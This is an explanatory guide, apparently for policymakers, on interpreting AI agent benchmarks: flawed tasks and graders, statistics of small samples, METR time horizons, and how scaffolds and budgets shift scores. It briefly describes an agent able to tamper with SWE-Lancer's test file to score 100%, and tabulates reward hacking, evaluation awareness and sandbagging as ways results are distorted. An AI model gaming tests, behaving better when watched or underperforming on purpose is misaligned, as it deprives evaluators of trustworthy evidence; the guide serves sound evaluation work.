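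Keeping the problems private is a better defence, provided they are private from the developers too. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, but its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Even without seeing the test problems, developers can write very similar ones for training. Tabassi and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents in held-out environments that differ meaningfully from anything in training.

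### Right answers marked wrong, and wrong ones marked right

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, covered 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 were flawed. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one set of tests called a function by a name that was not in the description, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description, and a further 5.1% had various other faults.

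The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems and amounts to 82 of them, or about 16% of the full 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty problems may therefore have accounted for most of the apparent room for improvement.

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so its audit was bad at finding tests that accept wrong answers, though it was good at finding tests that reject right ones. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found wrong answers being accepted in SWE-bench Verified, where agents passed 5.2% of the problems without a correct repair.

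OpenAI organised this audit of a benchmark that it had created and on which its own models compete. Epoch AI estimated an error rate of 5–10% and called it "relatively low" in an earlier review, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The new label is a useful second opinion, but not an independent repeat of the audit.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the total). Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.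 Since both reviews began from the same 286 tasks, neither could catch faults that the filter had missed.

A contributor to the online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* provides a partial outside check, reporting an audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it also counted tasks with tests so lax that incomplete repairs could pass. Without the tasks where that was the main fault, OpenAI's two counts fall to about 23% and 25%, which is closer to the contributor's range.

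FrontierMath, a set of problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, had far more errors than its owner, Epoch AI, expected. When Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. After people had checked the flags, Epoch AI released a new version in June with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

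Epoch audited its own benchmark, and outsiders cannot easily confirm the result because most of the problems are private. But the result is embarrassing to Epoch, which makes it more believable. The earlier estimates deserve less trust, because an owner's guess at the error rate is weak evidence until someone has checked every task.

Mathematical proofs can be checked more rigorously than most of the jobs people want agents to do. In the benchmark described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, models write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. An incorrect proof will not pass, but the problem itself may have been translated into Lean incorrectly. Epoch had AI translate 18 of the 68 problems and warns that there may be errors.

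### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues based their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is for both makers and users of benchmarks, on a study of 17 widely used ones. Its two main parts cover task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if, and only if, the agent completed the task. A third part covers reporting, such as whether the makers disclose known weaknesses and give the statistical uncertainty of the scores. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, they found that seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

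τ-bench tests how well agents handle customer requests. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks that the booking records have not changed. An agent that does nothing leaves them unchanged, so it scores 38%, which is higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time.

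This also makes higher scores hard to interpret. Suppose an agent scores 50% on these tasks. It may have handled half of the forbidden requests and half of the permitted ones correctly. Or, since 38 of every 100 requests are forbidden, it may have left the records alone in all 38 of those cases and completed only 12 of the 62 permitted requests (19%). An airline would want to know which happened, and it could find out if the makers reported the two groups separately. The makers could also require the agent to explain each refusal.

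Other faults let agents tamper with the marking. SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected file, but an agent could replace the contents without the password. It could therefore score 100% without doing any of the work. Zhu and colleagues showed that this was possible, not that any ranked agent had done it. (Reward hacking is a matter for a later section.)

The checklist has dozens of items, but an official can get much of the benefit by asking for the scores of two agents that don't try to solve the tasks. One does nothing, and the other lists every possible answer, a tactic that Zhu and colleagues say inflates τ-bench results by 40%. The benchmark needs repair if either agent scores well.

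### Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

Even when the tests are correct, work that passes them may not be good enough to use. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 AI-written repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair. They also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore uses 68% as the baseline for agents, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's repairs, its adjusted score is 50%.

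After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. The acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, or 35 points without the adjustment. Some of the rejected repairs were merely untidy, but others did not fix the fault or broke something else in the software.

METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a repair after comments. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human repairs. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The study is best taken as a warning that an agent that scores, say, 60% will not fix 60% of a project's faults to its maintainers' satisfaction without further help.

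The gap may be wider in research, where there is often no test to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model usually handles. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 in model fees for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

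The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

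Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, that the reviewers knew an AI had written them, and that the reviewers may have favoured their own approach. The reviewers are also co-authors of the study. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding had nearly all the same problems, so the choice of model is less likely to explain the result.

The study has no equivalent of METR's 68%, so nobody knows how the authors would have graded another human team that had six days. Conference reviewing is inconsistent even for human work. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Still, scores of 1 and 2 are far from borderline, and the criticisms are specific enough for other experts to check against the paper, which the researchers were free to release. The study is decent evidence that those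 agents could not do this kind of research unaided, but it is too small to show how often agents would fail at research in general.

### Who the humans were

Developers often announce that an agent has beaten people, but whether it has can depend on how the evaluator combines the people's results. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports a competition between teams of people and o4-mini, then the best AI system on the benchmark. The model solved 22% of the problems, which was more than the average team (19%) but fewer than the 35% that at least one team solved.

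Neither comparison is dishonest, but the second gives the humans several attempts and the model only one. To give the model the same number of attempts, the evaluator would have to run it once for each team and count every problem it solved at least once. The competition also used a small, unrepresentative selection of problems, so a three-point lead is weak evidence of greater ability.

The conditions matter as much as the counting. People who are short of time, lack their normal tools or have no reason to try hard will do badly, and the agent will look better than it is. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, which rewards care and not speed. For an agent that will handle airline bookings, the right comparison group is trained booking staff at their own desks. Students paid a flat fee per question would set a much lower bar. (The next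 section covers how METR times people at work.)

### Why a score can be too low

Some of the faults described above, such as tests that reject correct repairs, lower scores. Obstacles in the environment, such as blocked logins, do too. Besides the CAPTCHAs mentioned earlier, Kapoor and colleagues list rate limits, which block users who send too many requests, and fragile buttons and menus that software can fail to operate. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section no longer worked because websites had changed since the tasks were written. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points.

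Small budgets can also limit what agents achieve. FrontierMath makes a model submit its answer after 660,000 tokens, whether or not it has finished. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly when Epoch AI improved the scaffold, the environments and the token limits in February 2026. A larger budget does not always help, though. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left more than half of their model budget unspent.

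These errors matter most when someone offers a low score as evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous.

### Why benchmarks are worth keeping

Despite their many faults, benchmarks are still needed alongside realistic trials. They let researchers rank agents and let another team repeat the test exactly, which open-world evaluations cannot do. Even Kapoor and colleagues, who advocate open-world evaluations, cite the statistician David Donoho's view that shared benchmarks have been the "secret sauce" of progress in AI.

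Comparisons between models can also be sound even when errors make the absolute scores wrong. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. A wrong answer key lowers all models' scores about equally. Contamination can still distort comparisons, because one developer may have trained on the test problems while another excluded them.

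Repeating a benchmark on the same agent is useful too. El Filali and Bedar note that developers rerun a test after each change to check that nothing has broken. If a score drops by 20 points, something is probably wrong, even if nobody is sure what the original score meant. A regulator could require the same check whenever a company updates an approved agent. Repeatability also made the audits possible, because engineers could return to the same tasks to find out why models had failed.

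### An inspection list

An official who receives a benchmark result can ask for the following, starting with the cheapest.

1. Twenty tasks picked at random, to read with someone who does the job. That person can say which parts of the work are missing.
2. The scores of an agent that does nothing and an agent that lists every possible answer.
3. The date and source of the tasks, and the names of everyone with access to them. Results on tasks written after the model's training ended are worth much more.
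4. A description of the human comparison group, including how the evaluator chose them, their time, tools and pay, and whether the figure is for the average person, the best person or everyone combined.
5. A count of failures caused by blocked logins, broken websites and exhausted budgets.
6. A blind re-marking by experts of some passes and some failures, mixed with human work. Thirty passes are enough to catch a serious problem. If a tenth of all passes were wrong, the chance that 30 random ones would all be right is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%.
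7. The latest audit of the whole set, with the names of those who did it and those who paid. If the owner did the audit alone, an outside team should repeat part of it before anyone bases an important decision on the score.

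## Reading success rates, reliability and task length

Even when the tasks and grading are sound, a score comes from a limited number of attempts, and another set would have given a somewhat different score. Staff who advise policymakers need a few calculations, all of which can be done in a spreadsheet, to work out what conclusions a reported success rate supports.

### What ten attempts can show

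In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had agents attack a simulated computer network. They finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts at first, and in 6 of 10 in a later round. Ten attempts per round are too few to show that the agents' underlying success rate had doubled.

A 95% confidence interval is the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, it runs from about 7% to 65%. An agent with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times only about once in 40 such tests, and an agent with a true rate of 65% would succeed three times or fewer about as rarely. The interval for 6 in 10 is about 26% to 88%. (In most spreadsheets, the lower end for x successes in n attempts is BETA.INV(0.025, x, n − x + 1) and the upper end is BETA.INV(0.975, x + 1, n − x).)

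The intervals overlap a good deal, but that alone does not prove that nothing changed. A better check is how often chance would produce a gap at least this large. The two rounds had 9 successes in 20 attempts. If someone shuffled the 20 results and dealt them into two groups of ten, one group or the other would get six or more of the successes about 37% of the time. So the comparison can't establish whether the later agents were better, let alone twice as good.

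Even a real improvement could have several causes. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transect* that an agent's measured performance can depend heavily on its token budget and on the system around the model. Ten attempts at one simulated network also provide little evidence about other networks. But the results do show that agents can finish this attack and have done so more than once.

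More attempts would narrow the intervals. With 30 successes in 100 attempts and 60 in 100, the intervals would be about 21–40% and 50–70%, and the difference would be clear. But ten times as many attempts makes an interval only about three times narrower. Long tests are also expensive, so evaluators can afford few repetitions, according to Pilditch and colleagues, most of whom work at the institute. Officials will therefore keep receiving results based on ten attempts, and they should always ask for the counts behind a percentage.

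### When every attempt fails

If an agent's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate still reasonably compatible with no successes is the p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For an agent that fails all 10 attempts, this is 26%. For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

The last column of the table shows why this matters for security, assuming that the agent has the highest compatible rate and that an attacker can try ten times.

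| Result of the test | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten more tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 0 of 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 0 of 299 | 1% | 10% |
| 0 of 2,995 | 0.1% | 1% |

When a developer reports that an agent failed all ten attempts at a dangerous task, the result rules out very little. The agent may be incapable of the task, but ten failures are also consistent with a success rate of one in four.

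If an agent completes 59 purchases without a mistake, then by the same formula its error rate could still be as high as 5%. To claim fewer than one error in 1,000 purchases, a company needs about 3,000 error-free purchases in a row that resemble the ones its customers will make.

### Many runs of a few tasks

These formulas assume that every attempt is a separate piece of evidence, but repeated runs of one task usually are not if the claim is about tasks in general. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks, most of which each AI had attempted several times. An AI had the same result in every run of a task 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

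An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 20 tasks, runs each one ten times, and reports 100 successes in 200 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a confidence interval of 43–57%. But if the agent always succeeds at ten of the tasks and always fails at the other ten, the repeat runs add almost no information about its success rate on similar tasks. The interval should then be based on 10 successes in 20 tasks, which gives 27–73%.

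METR allows for this when it calculates its intervals. It draws thousands of random samples from its data, choosing groups of similar tasks first, then tasks within those groups, then runs of those tasks, and measures how much the result varies across the samples. An official can ask any evaluator whether its interval reflects the number of different tasks or only the number of runs. Repeated runs are still the right evidence when the question is about one job, such as whether an agent can break into a copy of one company's network.

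### Once in several tries, or every time

If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance of succeeding every time is p^k. Developers often label the first figure "pass@k" and the second "pass^k", and these labels are easy to confuse.

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries (the chance of eight failures is 0.2^8, or about 3 in a million), but it has only a 17% chance of succeeding all eight times (0.8^8). The first figure is useful when someone can check the results and keep the best one, as when looking for a flaw in a program. If a household lets an agent pay eight bills without checking them, the second figure is the relevant one.

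Both formulas can mislead if the agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others. Suppose it can always pay 80% of bills and can never pay the other 20%. If it gets eight tries at a bill picked at random, it has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once and the same chance of succeeding every time, because retrying never changes the result. With an average success rate of 80%, the chance of eight successes in eight tries at the same task can therefore be anywhere from 17% to 80%, so an evaluator should measure it directly instead of calculating it from the average.

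Consistency over repeated attempts is only part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, reports consistency, predictability and robustness separately. For an agent that orders goods, consistency means handling the same order equally well each time. Predictability means that people can tell in advance which orders it is likely to get wrong, and robustness means that it still works when a customer words a request differently or a shop redesigns its website. Two agents that each fail on 20% of orders have the same success rate, but the one with predictable failures is much easier to manage because staff can handle the difficult orders instead.

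### How small errors add up

The formula for the chance of succeeding every time also applies to the steps of a long task. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and any mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete it 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

Real agents can do better than 37% because they notice some of their mistakes. If the agent repairs half of its mistakes, its effective success rate is 99.5% per step, and it finishes the task about 61% of the time. Agents can also do worse. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely, at least in models that did not reason at length before answering. It also warns that asking a model to reconsider can lead it to replace right answers with wrong ones. The 37% figure is therefore a rough guide to why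 long tasks are hard, and should not replace a test of the whole task.

### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure an agent's ability by task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a particular kind of file from a list of four, took people a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, took eight hours.

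To find out how long each task takes a person, METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks under the same conditions as the agents, with bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that gives less weight to very slow times. METR ignores failed attempts, which probably makes the hardest tasks seem shorter than they are. For tasks with no usable human times, it relies on estimates.

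Next, the agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and METR records each run as a success or failure. METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale, one hour is as far from two hours as four hours is from eight. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

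METR (2026) explains that a five-hour horizon describes how much human work an agent can replace, not how long the agent can work alone, and that agents are usually much faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times are also based on newcomers to the work. On a handful of faults in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, a task that METR rates at two hours would take an experienced insider between 7 and 24 minutes.

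### Working out the slope

The steeper the curve, the faster an agent becomes unreliable as tasks get longer. Readers can calculate the steepness from the 50% and 80% horizons. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

The calculation uses odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 50% the odds are 1, and at 80% they are 4. A logistic curve is a straight line when the vertical axis shows the natural logarithm of the odds, which rises from 0 to 1.39 between these two points. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, because log₂(289/27) = 3.42. The slope is therefore 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. (METR's formula uses natural logarithms of task length, which makes the same slope 0.58.)

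A slope of 0.41 means that the odds of failure rise by half each time a task doubles in length. The curve gives a success rate for any task length. For Opus 4.5, the success rate is about 71% on one-hour tasks and 30% on 20-hour tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 on METR's original tasks, which makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's curve was shallower, so its 80% horizon was nearly 11 times shorter than its 50% horizon. The headline of "nearly five hours" therefore gave an especially generous impression of what this model could do reliably.

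In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord considers a simpler account, in which agents fail at a constant rate for each minute of a task. If they did, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes. Kwa and colleagues' figures imply only 10 to 15 minutes, so agents seem to fail on short tasks more often than a constant rate would predict. The gap may partly reflect METR's choice of curve, which tends to make 80% horizons too short.

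### The latest figures and how firm they are

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second version of its test, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The first four rows of the table are from that release. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from March 2026, and the interval for that figure is from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
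|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |

Between the January and March figures, METR removed an extra term from its curve fitting that had made the curves slightly too shallow. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the January values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high.

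The intervals are widest for the newest models because METR had too few hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs many tasks that are shorter than that length and many that are longer. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, none takes over 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of the 31. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An official should read any figure above that limit from this version of the test as "more than about 16 hours."

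METR (2026) also tested how much its results depend on its choices. Counting only the private tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because the model had done very well on a few public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Correcting for errors in the task lengths might reduce the horizon by 25–40%, although METR is very unsure of this. One person's time on a task is typically within a factor of three of the task's true length, and an estimated time is typically within a factor of four.

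In one check, METR's analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had improved. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so removing them made the curve steeper and it fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Most of these changes leave the horizon inside the published interval, so the interval deserves more attention than the headline figure.

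METR published a newer test on 20 November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure is third-hand, and the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. Before quoting it, staff should look up METR's uncertainty interval and how many of the long tasks people actually completed.

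### Is 50% the right bar?

Critics object that an agent that fails half the time is useless for most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that progress looks much more modest when the bar is an 80% success rate, and thinks people risk reading too much into even those figures because the tasks are so unrealistic. He also complains that METR's figures for how long the tasks take people come from a small and biased sample.

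METR defends the 50% bar mainly on practical grounds. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short and almost free of faults, since one broken task in a hundred would spoil the result. Opus 4.5 illustrates the problem, because extending its curve to 99% would give a horizon of about seven seconds, a figure that reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability. METR also points out that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively in the original study, and expects the same at higher success rates.

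The practical argument is sound, but even if both horizons grow at the same rate, the 80% horizon stays behind the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, it is 2.3 doublings behind, or about 16 months at the original rate. METR's statement about 99% is only an expectation. A regulator who needs an agent to be right 99% of the time cannot get that assurance from a time horizon, and should ask for something like the 299 flawless attempts calculated above. For misuse, the 50% horizon if anything understates the risk, because an attacker who fails can try again.

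METR accepts much of the criticism that its tasks are unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as changing conditions or irreversible mistakes. Success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point on the messiness score. But agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which suggests that messiness shortens agents' time horizons without slowing the growth of those horizons.

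That evidence does not answer Witkin, because no task scored above 8 out of 16, and Kwa and colleagues think that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The November test came closer to such work, and the agents did badly. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can mark is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do equally long work that calls for judgement.

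### Extending the trend

Many claims about what agents will soon do depend on extending METR's trend. The calculation needs a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues chose a target of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Reaching that from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would take log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings.

The forecast depends mostly on which past period it is based on. METR's January release gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, which puts the target about 24, 16 or 11 months away, respectively. The forecast also depends on the starting task length. At 131 days per doubling, starting from 5 hours instead of 66 (the two ends of Opus 4.6's interval) delays the target by about 16 months.

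Changing the tasks also changes the measured trend. When METR moved from its original test to Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the agents were not improving any faster. The change came from lower estimates for older models and higher ones for some newer models. The original test also had few tasks of the length that mattered most. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, points out that the best models' horizons that year were between one and four hours, and that only 14 tasks fell in that range.

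Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially so far, but they see no reason to assume the trend will hold for tasks longer than those in the present data. Progress could suddenly look faster if difficulty rises slowly over some range of task lengths, or slower if it rises steeply.

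METR defends the exponential curve because it fits the past much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, and because METR has seen no sign of growth levelling off. This is a fair defence of the curve as a description of the past, but METR also says that a curve that later levels off looks exponential in its early part. The original paper calls its extrapolation "naive" and attributes most of the uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to the difference between test tasks and real work.

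Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this difference is already visible. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. The length of tasks that agents completed at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Four months at one company is a short record, and if staff give newer agents harder jobs, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. But a regulator who cares about ordinary workplaces should give this kind of evidence more weight than a trend in test results.

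The trend has held up reasonably well on the tests themselves. Starting from 12 hours in February, the 131-day doubling time gives about 36 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. That is close to the working week in Faisal's article, but the figures come from different tests, and the slower and faster doubling times give 25 and 62 hours. METR's intervals are so wide that the new figure hardly favours any of the three doubling times. Another forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the growth rate at about tenfold a year early in 2026 and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is the same tenfold rate, so growth has not slowed yet.

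A forecast of this kind is good enough for deciding when to test again. If the month-long target could be 11 or 24 months away, a regulator can schedule new tests before the earlier date at little cost. It would be much harder to justify banning or approving a product because a trend line is projected to reach 167 hours.

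## Bringing out full ability and spotting distorted results

A test with sound tasks, fair marking and plenty of runs can still give a misleading score. The evaluators may have set the agent up badly, or the agent may have cheated, recognised the test or underperformed on purpose. These problems can raise or lower the score, and they weaken different claims.

| Problem | Usual effect on the result | How it shows | Claim it weakens most |
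|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Ability looks too low | The score rises with a better scaffold or a larger budget | "It cannot do X" |
| Reward hacking | Ability looks too high | Transcripts show the agent exploiting the scoring | "It can do X" and "it soon will" |
| Evaluation awareness | Behaviour usually looks too good | The agent mentions the test, or acts differently when clues are removed | "It does not do X unasked" |
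| Sandbagging | Ability looks too low | The agent fails tasks easier than ones it passes, or improves suddenly after a little training | "It cannot do X" |

### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two best scores for it on the same day, 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

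The two scaffolds differed mainly in what information the model kept between moves. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has a Standard scaffold that gives every developer's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other scaffold, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets long.

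OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the scaffold greatly affects results. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The best run with that scaffold was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

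ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they have different uses. The common interface allows a fair comparison between models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do when set up as its developer intends. An official who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous needs the higher figure, since an attacker has no reason to choose the worse set-up.

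Comparing scores from different scaffolds is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though those figures came from different scaffolds. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

### Plotting results against budget

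Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried a range of caps, and its *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting the results as a curve. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens each, 50% with 3 million and 60% with 10 million. The curve is still rising, so 60% is a lower bound on what the agent can do. If the figures were 40%, 58% and 59%, more tokens would probably add little.

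Token caps understate an agent's ability most on long tasks. In cybersecurity and software engineering, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. An hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

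The budget also affects forecasts. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Two evaluators could therefore test the same models on the same tasks and honestly report different rates of progress.

A flat curve shows that the budget isn't limiting the agent, but the scaffold still might be. ARC Prize spent $48,000 running Astra at medium reasoning effort with the Standard scaffold, and it scored 38.6%. A better scaffold would have helped far more than additional spending. Evaluators should therefore plot a curve for at least two scaffolds, including the one the developer uses in its own products. If both curves flatten at about the same low level, it becomes much more credible that the agent cannot do the task. If one scaffold does far better, there is room for improvement, and evaluators should keep looking for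 more.

How the agent uses its token budget also matters. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests that allowed the agent 5 to 30 million tokens per run, automatically summarised its earlier work and let it submit up to 999 answers. Like any score that counts the best of many tries, the results are better evidence of what a determined attacker could do than of everyday reliability.

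Developers can fairly object that an evaluator could always have spent more. The budget should depend on whom the rule is meant to stop. If the concern is an amateur with a few hundred dollars, a test with that budget, plus an allowance for falling prices, is enough. Testing what a hostile state could do requires a much larger budget. Extra tokens also help little when an agent has no good way to check its work. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the scores of every model AISI tested levelled off within the usual budget.

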